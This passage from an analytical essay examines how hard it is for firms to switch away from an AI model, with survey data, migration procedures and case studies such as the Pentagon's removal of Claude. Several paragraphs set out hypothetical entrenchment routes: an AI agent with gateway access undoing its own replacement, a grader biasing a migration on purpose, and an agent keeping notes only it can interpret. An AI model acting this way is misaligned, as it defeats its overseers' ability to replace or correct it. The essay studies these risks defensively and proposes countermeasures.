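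These results support the objection more than they weaken it. A firm can leave a bad model without a sophisticated router, as long as it has a second model that can do the work and a way to send requests to it. Wang and colleagues also found only weak specialisation among 26 models, so a model that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at the others. However, their tests used single questions in English with checkable answers, so they do not show that one model can take over another's half-finished project.

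Two models with the same average performance can also differ within a single kind of work. After a swap, the insurer's overall error rate may not change, but the new model will mishandle some claims that the old one handled correctly.

### A planned migration

A firm that is not in a hurry can find such differences before its customers do. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Build an evaluation set. The insurer collects, say, 400 past claims, including rare and awkward ones, and records what a good result would be for each.
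2. Run both models on the same inputs. Suppose the old model alone succeeds on 20 claims and the new one alone on 12. The new model is 8 claims worse, or 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. Staff still need to read the 20 failures, because one of them might involve a large wrongful payment.
3. Adjust the prompts and tool descriptions for the new model, then test it on claims that nobody used while making the adjustments.
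4. Shift traffic in stages, perhaps 1 per cent of requests, then 10, then half. If the insurer handles 100,000 requests a day and the new model makes a serious error once in every 2,000, a day at 1 per cent has about a 39 per cent chance of producing one. A day at 10 per cent has a 99 per cent chance.
5. Keep a way back. The old model's prompts, settings and contract stay in place until the new one has proved itself.

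This procedure assumes that the old model is safe, so a firm that suspects misalignment would have to change the procedure. Moving traffic slowly leaves the suspect model handling most of the work for days or weeks, and rolling back would return traffic to that same model. The firm would do better to have a third model ready, or staff who can take over the most sensitive tasks. The evaluation set also needs more care, because if the insurer treated the old model's past decisions as correct, a replacement would score higher by copying the old model's faults.

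It is unclear how much work the third step takes. Anthropic advises customers who have adjusted a prompt extensively for OpenAI's models to consider reworking it for Claude, and Waehner writes that a prompt tuned for one model is "rarely optimal" for another, but neither gives a measurement. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. The formats that suited one model were only weakly related to those that suited another. Current models are far more capable and may be less fragile, so the figure is best read as a reason to retest prompts after a swap, not as an estimate of what a firm would lose today.

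Staff also have to learn how the new model behaves. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in a theoretical model that a developer finds it harder to keep customers whose experience carries over to a rival.

### Who controls the switch

The firm may not control where its requests go. Some providers route requests within their own products, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Waehner warns that several companies that sell routers also want to sell models. Besanson's mathematical analysis in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) finds that a company that owns both an assistant and the model behind it can profit from steering users towards its own services. He expects gateways to weaken this incentive where they let customers leave easily. His analysis assumes a single dominant provider, so it identifies a motive but does not measure how often companies act on it.

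A router can also be limited to one developer's models. Nadir, one of the products that Wang and colleagues tested, chose only among Claude models. It could move a customer from an expensive model to a cheaper one, but it had no alternative for a customer who had lost confidence in Anthropic or the Claude family.

Every request also depends on the gateway itself. Suppose each of two providers is available 99 per cent of the time, their failures are independent, and the gateway is available 99.9 per cent of the time. A firm using one provider directly would lose about 88 hours a year. With the gateway and both providers it would lose about 10, nearly all from gateway failures. This is much less downtime, but a gateway fault cuts off both providers at once. Providers can also fail together, which would make the real figure worse. A firm can limit the damage by keeping a direct connection to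 at least one provider and testing it from time to time.

The gateway is also a security concern, because it holds the access keys for every model and controls which one receives each request. Anyone who can change its settings can undo a swap, or send part of the traffic back to the old model with few people noticing. An AI agent that maintains the insurer's software may have that access. The insurer could then order its staff to replace the agent while the agent could still change the setting they would use to replace it.

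Models also help decide which model is used, in less obvious ways. A trained router is often a model, and so is the grader that checks answers in a cascade or scores the candidates in a migration. A firm may also ask an agent to rewrite the firm's prompts and run the tests. The convenient choice is the agent it already uses, which could be the one it is thinking of replacing.

A model that grades answers can favour its own without any plan to do so. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than human judges did, and that an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used a larger set of human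 ratings and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave systematically higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models in the same family.

Some of this preference may be deserved, since a strong model's answers are better than most. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was correct, but when a strong model's answer was wrong, it was especially prone to prefer that answer anyway. All three studies used models that newer ones have overtaken, so the size of the effect in current graders is uncertain.

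Even a modest bias in the grader could decide a close contest. Suppose human judges would prefer the new model's answers in 55 per cent of comparisons, but a grader from the old model's family lowers that share by 10 points, to 45 per cent. The firm then keeps the old model. This bias need not be deliberate, but a misaligned grader could produce the same result on purpose and would be hard to tell apart from one that is only biased.

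The insurer can avoid most of the problem by using checks that need no judgement, such as whether the payment matches the policy. Where judgement is needed, it can use a grader from neither model family, hide which model wrote each answer, and have staff mark a sample. It also needs at least one person who can change the gateway's settings without going through an AI agent and has practised doing it.

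## The reply that switching is harder than it looks

A gateway can send the insurer's requests to another model within minutes. The reply to the objection is that models are interchangeable only at the point where one program passes text to another. After a year of real work, a firm has built instructions, tools, records, tests and habits around a particular model, and a new gateway setting changes none of them. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, describes the startup's move between the two models for its AI email and calendar assistant. He reports that changing the model's name was easy, and that the work was in proving that users would still trust the assistant.

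### What a firm has to rebuild

To replace a model that has handled its claims for a year, the insurer may have to redo seven things.

- Tuned prompts: staff have adjusted the instructions until this model followed them reliably, and an agent's instructions can run to many pages. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, quote a business leader who says that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI". Changing how an agent handles one step can also upset every later step.
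- Harness: the insurer can keep a harness that it wrote itself. But some firms use a provider's own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Taboga notes that they have set its permissions and built it into the automated process that tests their software.
- Stored memory: past conversations, and the personalisation that a provider builds on them, do not travel easily to another provider.
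- Fine-tuning: some firms train a model further on their own examples. They can keep the examples, but they have to pay to train the replacement.
- Staff skill: people have learned where this model fails and how to word a request so that it doesn't.
- Security approval: somebody has to review the new provider, issue access keys and decide which records the new model may see.
- Trust earned by testing: the insurer knows how often the old model makes a serious mistake because it has watched the model handle thousands of claims. It has no such record for the new one.

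Not all of these obstacles to switching are getting worse. Wang and colleagues at a16z found that firms were fine-tuning less, because newer models did nearly as well when given the same material in a prompt, and a prompt is easier to move to another model.

Approval may be the hardest step to speed up, because adding engineers does not help. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling, a right to audit, and a company they can hold liable. Open weights downloaded from the internet come with none of these. The cheapest replacements may therefore be unavailable to the organisations whose work is most dangerous to interrupt. In the removal-loss formula, such delays lengthen the changeover, and the resulting loss can exceed the cost of the migration work.

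### Know-how that belongs to one model family

Xu and colleagues use a theoretical model with two periods and three companies to show how staff skill alone can keep a customer from switching. In the first period, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a firm that builds an application on someone else's model. The deployer decides how much effort to spend on adapting the model to its users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model that is equally capable before any adaptation.

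Let *Q*₁ be the deployer's effort in the first period. In this simplified world, it also equals the quality of the application and how much people use it. Let *Q*₂ be the effort in the second period. Adapting a model in the second period then costs

if the deployer stays: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + *η*₂)]

if the deployer leaves: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *η*₁)(1 + *η*ₑ)]

Here *c* sets the general level of costs, and *k* measures how much each unit of past use reduces the cost of further work on the same model family. The *η* terms stand for openness, meaning the documentation, tools and weights a developer makes available. *η*₁ and *η*₂ are the incumbent's openness in the first and second periods, and *η*ₑ is the entrant's. The incumbent's early openness, *η*₁, reduces the cost of leaving because some published tools and settings also work with a rival's model.

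In the case that Xu and colleagues analyse, both developers charge the same low fee in the second period and are as open as they can be, so *η*₂ and *η*ₑ are equal and cancel out. The deployer stays if

*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

A customer stays with the incumbent if its experience with the incumbent's model saves it at least as much as the incumbent's published material would save it on adapting the rival's model.

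Suppose some adaptation work would cost a deployer 182 without the help of experience or published material. Experience reduces the cost to 130 (182 / 1.4) if the deployer stays with the incumbent, and published material reduces it to 140 (182 / 1.3) if the deployer switches to the entrant. The deployer therefore stays, even though the entrant's model is just as good and its fee is the same.

But leaving would cost this deployer just 7 per cent or so of its operating profit. That is enough to keep a customer who cares only about money, but it is a modest price for getting rid of a dangerous model. The condition establishes only which model is cheaper, and a decision about safety depends on how much cheaper it is.

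Some of the deployer's experience may also carry over to the entrant's model. If half of it did, the cost of leaving would be divided by a further 1.2, the work would cost about 117 with the entrant, and the deployer would switch. Nobody has a good general figure for the share that carries over. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of experience by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and then comparing their costs on new adaptation tasks.

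The incumbent developer influences the result. When experience matters little, its best strategy is to charge a high fee, publish everything and let the customer leave later. When experience matters more, it publishes less so that the rival gains less from its disclosures. When experience matters a great deal, it cuts its early fee to get customers using the model, and can then publish more. These are ordinary commercial decisions by a company, and the AI model itself plays no part in them.

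### Evidence from OpenRouter

On OpenRouter, a customer can switch models by changing a name in the request. If customers stay with a model even there, they probably have a reason other than the interface.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of comparable models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not visibly change. Customers were changing versions within one model family. Google released two strong models during the same period. Neither visibly reduced use of rival models, and both seem to have attracted new work.

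Price and test scores do not explain why Claude kept its users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark in its ordinary mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent, yet customers used it less. Fradkin offers several explanations, including qualities that benchmarks miss, brand loyalty, and coding tools that work better with Claude. Only the last is clearly a switching cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also very new, and its first version on OpenRouter limited how much developers could use it.

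Fradkin also found that each of four popular applications used a mix of models. Programmers using the coding tools Cline and Roo Code chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often and Gemini 2.5 Pro next. This is multi-homing by the application, but it doesn't show that individual programmers used both models, since some could have used only Claude and others only Gemini.

A more basic limit is that these data record what customers did when a new model arrived, while the objection concerns what they would do if an old one were removed. Someone who ignores every new release may still have an acceptable second choice. OpenRouter's customers were also mostly programmers and people chatting with fictional characters, and its records leave out ChatGPT.

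Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found frequent turnover among the leading models and developers, which gives the objection some support. But they also found open models cost 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. A price gap that large should not last if customers saw the two as equivalent.

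Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, handled on average 80 per cent of OpenRouter's monthly tokens at about six times the price of open ones. (Taboga, who dates the records to May to September 2025, gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of eight, so the multiple seems to depend on how one averages.) According to MIT Sloan, open models had about 90 per cent of the performance of closed ones at release, and the best reallocation of work between the two would have saved about $25 billion a year worldwide.

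Taboga interprets the premium as what customers pay for reliability, integration and not having to migrate. That is plausible, but some customers may have wanted the missing 10 per cent of performance, which can matter a great deal in a long task. Nagle, one of the researchers, also works with an organisation that promotes open software, and the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* presents the result as billions of dollars in possible savings. OpenRouter carried just under 1 per cent of the market.

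The 80 per cent figure is now out of date. In June 2026, Tunguz's *Competition is a discovery procedure* put open-weight models at 69.1 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and closed models at 30.9 per cent. Taboga's estimates cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI over a longer period. The "all other models" column below is his total minus the figures for those four companies' closed models.

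| Week beginning | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Share of the four companies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while use of everything else grew almost sixteenfold. Customers were evidently willing to use other models on a large scale, but the four companies' share could have fallen entirely because of new work, without customers moving any existing work. Some customers surely did leave, and others took their place, but the totals don't show how many.

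a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* tracks how long OpenRouter users keep using a model, grouped by when they first tried it. People who start early, when a model can do something that previous ones couldn't, tend to stay, while those who start later more often leave for the next release. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, well above the rate for later groups.

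Even in these loyal groups, most users had left within five months. Those who remained may have included many with demanding work built around the model, the group that matters most here. It is hard to tell whether they could not leave or saw no reason to. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back, which suggests that trying a rival was easy for them.

### Surveys of executives

Surveys can ask firms directly what they would lose, although the companies that pay for them usually sell something related to the answer. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, surveyed 542 US executives and decision-makers between 30 January and 6 February 2026. All of them worked at organisations that were paying at least one AI vendor. The survey asked what would happen if their main vendor's services ended tomorrow:

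- 6 per cent could stop using it without interruption;
- 20 per cent would lose efficiency but keep their core functions;
- 47 per cent said that at least one key business function would stop working correctly;
- 27 per cent said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations.

Zapier combines the last two groups to report that 74 per cent would face disruption or were wholly reliant. Because a loss "tomorrow" allows no time for a replacement, these answers reflect the harm from an interruption and give little evidence of the harm that would remain after a changeover. "AI vendor" is also broader than a model provider, and could include a company whose product runs on another company's model.

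In Zapier's survey, 89 per cent of respondents thought they could change vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate between AI platforms, and 58 per cent of those said the attempt had failed or had taken significantly more effort than expected. Zapier treats this as a gap between confidence and reality. But the 58 per cent combines failed migrations with successful ones that took extra effort, and the successful ones could still have finished within four weeks, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Those who reported failure or extra effort make up about 38 per cent of the whole sample, so at least 27 per cent of the sample must have had one of these problems and still think they could switch within four weeks.

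Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* recommends a "neutral automation layer" and offers Zapier as one. Dataiku has a similar interest, since it sells a platform on which firms manage models from different providers. Its survey of 600 chief information officers (CIOs) worldwide, conducted with the Harris Poll, found that 81 per cent expected to rely on at least two providers of language models in 2026, and 55 per cent had already switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs. Some respondents may have counted moving to a newer model from the same provider as switching.

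a16z invests in OpenAI, as it discloses. Its 2025 survey of 100 CIOs found that 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, and concluded that agents had made switching harder. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies, whom a research vendor had selected and not sampled at random. By then 81 per cent were using or testing three or more model families, compared with 68 per cent less than a year before. Wang, Kahl and Xu again say that switching costs are rising, and connect this with OpenAI customers who still use its older models. However, they also report that those models often "work well enough", and a customer in that position has little reason to move even if moving is free.

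In these surveys, most firms use several providers, and most also expect trouble if they lost one. These findings are compatible because the same firms can be in both groups. In Zapier's sample, 44 per cent used several vendors at once, so at least 18 per cent used several vendors and still expected disruption or total reliance. According to the a16z surveys, firms buy from several providers mainly because different models suit different jobs, and only partly to avoid dependence. This likely explains the overlap, since many firms may have no tested backup for a given job.

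An insurer that uses one company's model for claims and another company's model for writing software can still switch more easily than an insurer with one provider. It already has a contract with the second company and has reviewed that company's security, so it could skip the steps that engineers cannot speed up. Some of its staff also know how the second model behaves, but it would have to rewrite the claims prompts and test that model on claims.

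### Firms that moved

Lindy is the most detailed example of a firm that left. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic had been costing the company more than its payroll of over two dozen people. He announced in June 2026 that all of Lindy's traffic had moved to DeepSeek-V4. Škvorc reports that Lindy moved most of its traffic, including work that had run on Claude and Gemini, to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which another company, Atlas Cloud, runs for it. Claude Sonnet still answers when a user asks for it or a task needs a more capable model. Costs fell by about 90 per cent on the work that moved.

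The engineers followed the usual steps of a planned migration. They replayed real tasks through several candidate models, adjusted the prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched the old setup, and shifted traffic gradually. They also had to test the hosting companies, because the same model could score differently on different hosts. As traffic moved, they checked the quality of live answers and whether people kept using the product. Škvorc thinks the last check needs at least a few weeks.

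Lindy had reason to be careful. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, passed the replayed tasks but failed almost immediately with real users, one of whom felt that the assistant had had brain surgery overnight. If Lindy had switched everyone based on the first tests, all its customers would have been given that model.

The migration is good evidence against any claim that firms are stuck. A small company replaced the most important component of its product within a couple of months. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions* reports that Crivello would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, so he evidently doesn't consider switching back too difficult either.

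But Lindy had skilled engineers, a very large saving to pay for their time, and no deadline. It could also keep Claude for the hardest tasks, which would make no sense for a firm that had stopped trusting Claude. A firm that loses a model at short notice, as some did in 2026, has to do the same work but move users to the replacement before the tests are complete. Lindy's experience is therefore evidence that the removal loss is manageable for a capable firm with time to prepare, but it is weaker evidence about a hospital that has a week to switch.

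### Costs that fall and costs that grow

Better tools are making some of this work easier. Lindy used a program that tries changes to a prompt and keeps those that raise the test scores, which replaces much of the hand-editing. AI coding agents can rewrite the software that connects a model to a firm's systems, convert its tool descriptions and run the comparisons. Firms can also reuse a good set of test cases, so later migrations should take less work.

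Switching gets harder where an agent accumulates state, meaning information from past work that affects what it does next. The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate* describes Lindy's newer product, an AI coworker that works in a company's chat system, connects to all its tools and builds up the context of an entire team. After two years, such an agent may have stored which supplier always pays late and why the finance department rejects a certain form, and some of that may not be written down anywhere else. Zapier mentions a smaller version of the problem, the "temporary" workflow adjustments that nobody documented.

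Together, the two trends can raise or lower the total cost of switching. Suppose rewriting prompts and code costs 40, and each month of an agent's accumulated state costs 1 to rebuild. Leaving after ten months costs 50. Two years later, better tools have halved the rewriting cost to 20, but the firm now has 34 months of state to rebuild, so leaving costs 54. If the firm has kept the state in readable files that another model can use, rebuilding it might cost a quarter as much, and the total would be under 30.

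The customer also depends on whichever company stores the state. Lindy Teammate's memory belongs to Lindy's product, so a customer with two years of it would find it harder to leave Lindy. Lindy might still be able to change the underlying model, provided the new model can make good use of the old one's notes. If the model's provider stores the memory instead, that provider becomes harder to leave.

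All of this friction favours the model already in place, whether it is safer or more dangerous than its potential replacement, and whether or not it sought the advantage. A firm's difficulty in leaving a model is therefore no evidence that the model tried to cause it. Xu and colleagues' deployer, for example, stays with its model because of what its own staff have learned.

A misaligned system would nevertheless get this protection without doing anything suspicious. The accumulated state would give it the most room to add to that protection, for instance by keeping notes that only it could interpret or by leaving out the reasons for its decisions. A careless agent would leave equally poor notes. The insurer can check for poor notes, whatever the cause, by giving a rival model the agent's notes and some half-finished claims every few months and seeing whether it can complete the claims.

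## What happened when models were withdrawn or went down

The executives in those surveys were estimating what they would lose. In the five cases below, from August 2025 to December 2026, users lost access to a model, or faced losing it, because of a government, a provider or a data-centre fault. No one removed a model in these cases because they suspected it of misalignment, but the cases can still show whether a replacement was ready, how long the change took, and whether people went along with it.

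### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude reached the US military's classified networks in late 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that it was the only large language model publicly known to run there until early 2026. The Department of Defense then asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using Claude. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) describes the designation as a penalty usually reserved for companies from adversarial countries. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

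Hegseth's order applied to Anthropic as a provider, so the Pentagon could not fall back on another Claude model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that an appeals court later upheld the designation partly because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The Pentagon needed another company's model that was approved for classified work, and it had very few options. xAI had received its approval only that week, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. A commercial customer leaving Anthropic on the same day could have chosen among several comparable models.

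A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping in a different model was simple, and the magazine said it took minutes. But Palantir had also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how analysts use Maven to access satellite images and drone footage, which Claude and other models then process for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the system used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, according to a report carried by Air Force Times. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

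Each replacement also needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

Kahn also worried about the people using the new model. Operators who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look, and they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Suppose each model gets 2 per cent of its summaries wrong, and analysts catch 80 per cent of Claude's errors but only half of the new model's. The share of all summaries that are wrong and go unnoticed rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent, even though the models are equally accurate. Comparing their test scores would not reveal this loss, which should shrink as the analysts learn the new model's mistakes.

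Replacing Claude was in one respect easier for the Pentagon than it would be for a firm that has handed its work to agents. Kahn described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot's, running on top of existing software in a few controlled places, with no connection to weapons. But some units had gone further and created agents to sift through large amounts of data, which developers complained to Reuters they would lose.

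Forecasts of how long the removal would take varied widely. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said the work was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave MeriTalk the same statement.

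The removal therefore took 220 days and ended more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. The department has not explained the delay, which Kahn took as a sign that these systems are "not just plug and play". But the removal took only about 60 per cent of the time in Saunders' shorter estimate, and the department was fighting a war. Saunders was estimating formal recertification, though, and the department hasn't disclosed how many of its systems went through the full process.

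The accounts of Maven also conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use in the week before the October statement, for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and several mentioned its use through Maven. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions off Claude while some staff kept using it elsewhere. It is also unclear what Michael was counting when he said 90 per cent. If he was counting software systems, and the remaining tenth were the busiest, much of the work could still have depended on Claude.

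Even the end date is somewhat uncertain. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, but one hedged answer on a site that reposts other outlets' material is weak evidence against the department's unqualified statement.

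### What the Pentagon lost, and who resisted

While the order was still reaching staff, an official told Reuters that people were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in programs such as Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which many of them had used to write software. An IT contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Michael gave a much more positive account in September, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than either. Neither account is neutral, since he was defending his own policy and Reuters' sources were mostly anonymous people who had liked the old tool. Both may also be accurate for different months, because OpenAI improved its models in between.

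In Vincent's report, an official who pays for Claude at home said that 20 minutes with it achieved what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which offered no API access and did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. Those limits would slow down any model, so the comparison does not show that Claude is better than other models.

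People at several levels resisted the move. One contractor said career IT staff hated it because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI. Some staff deliberately replaced Claude slowly because they were still using it to build automated workflows, so parts of the department became more dependent on it during the months set aside for phasing it out. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Another official said colleagues were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

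Smaller organisations began sooner. Alexander Harstrick's firm, J2 Ventures, invests in defence start-ups. Within about a week of the ban, he told CNBC that ten of its companies had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These companies had contracts to protect and fewer old systems to rebuild, but their migrations had only just begun when Harstrick spoke.

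None of these accounts suggests that Claude encouraged the delays. Habit, unfinished work and the hope of a settlement explain them well enough.

The case counts against a strong version of premise 3, on which operators refuse to accept the burden of removing a model. The Pentagon accepted it over the objections of its own staff. But it also kept using Claude in a war for most of those seven months, including to help find targets. Officials would hardly have allowed this if they had expected the model to sabotage operations. They may have seen no danger in the model itself, or they may have been unable to do without it at first; the public record fits both. The case is good evidence that a large, slow organisation can replace a model on a schedule, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency.

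A second removal should be quicker because the Pentagon now has contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said its reliance on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, but Anthropic says that use in civilian agencies rose about 20-fold in a year. Nobody has independently verified that figure, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Claude could also return to the Pentagon. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

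### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It disabled both three days later, after a US export-control directive, and restored them about 18 days after that. The default fallback was another Claude model.

Customers got through this easily, but they had barely begun to depend on the new models. Three days is enough time for a firm to try out a model and perhaps adjust a few prompts, but not to build up a year of agent memory or retrain its staff. Whatever firms were using on 8 June was probably still in place.

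The fallback also gave customers little reason to try a rival. In the earlier example, a firm's preferred model yields 100 a week. If the older Claude model yields 97 and needs no migration, the firm would lose about 8 by using it for 18 days. It would lose about 152 by moving to a competitor's model that also yields 97, mostly because of the two-week changeover and the migration work. A sensible firm would therefore accept the older Claude model and wait. The episode thus provides some evidence about replacing one version with another in the same model family, but almost no evidence about replacing the family. A customer that has to leave the provider, as in the Pentagon's case, would not have this fallback.

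The suspension shows how little operators' consent can matter. Anthropic could disable the models without its customers' agreement, however reluctant they might have been to lose access. Customers who depended on the models could still have put pressure on the company or the government, and they would have had far more reason to do so if the suspension had come after two years of use.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

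OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, without warning users. GPT-5 did better on standard tests, but many people complained that it was colder, and some compared the change to losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it again.

At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Devoted users protested again, but this time OpenAI withdrew the model anyway.

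The 0.1 per cent figure understates how common attachment to GPT-4o was among people who could still choose it, because free users no longer could. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. That group was still small and could not stop the retirement in February, but the wider protest in August had reversed OpenAI's decision within days.

Sourbut expected this emotional dependence to matter. Firms whose software called GPT-4o through the API did not lose access in August 2025, because OpenAI kept the model available there.

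Of the five cases, GPT-4o's comes closest to a model making its own removal harder. People defended it because of how it had talked to them, whereas people at the Pentagon defended Claude largely because of what they had built with it. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to win defenders, and training that rewards answers people like would be expected to produce a warm, agreeable style. But a system that was trying to win defenders could use the same behaviour.

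### The Cursor cut-off that never came

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would add no new ones before then. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It pointed out that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also mentioned its responsibility for how people would use Astra, a more capable model it was about to release.

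Cursor's users had 76 days' notice. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) suggested choosing another model within Cursor, installing OpenAI's own coding extension, or connecting a personal OpenAI access key. The key would have covered chat and ordinary agent requests but not autocomplete, background agents or automations. A programmer who only asked the model questions could have carried on almost as before, but one who had set up automations would have had to move them to another model.

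Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that his company would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small. Even if his figure is right, every user could have sent one request in twenty to OpenAI's models, or one user in twenty could have sent all their requests there. In the second case, a small group would have borne almost the whole loss.

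OpenAI did not carry out the threat. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but the companies have given no details. Clubic also repeats two unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch about the motives: OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before its stock-market listing, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion.

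Because the cut-off never happened, the case is not evidence of how quickly programmers would have replaced OpenAI's models or what they would have lost. It is more useful as evidence about OpenAI, which said publicly that it could not trust a customer with its technology and 96 days later agreed to supply that customer with its most capable model. The new protections may have dealt with the problem. But if TechCrunch's guess is right, OpenAI also had something to lose from the withdrawal. The removal-loss formula omits that loss because it counts only what users lose.

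### The outages of 3 September

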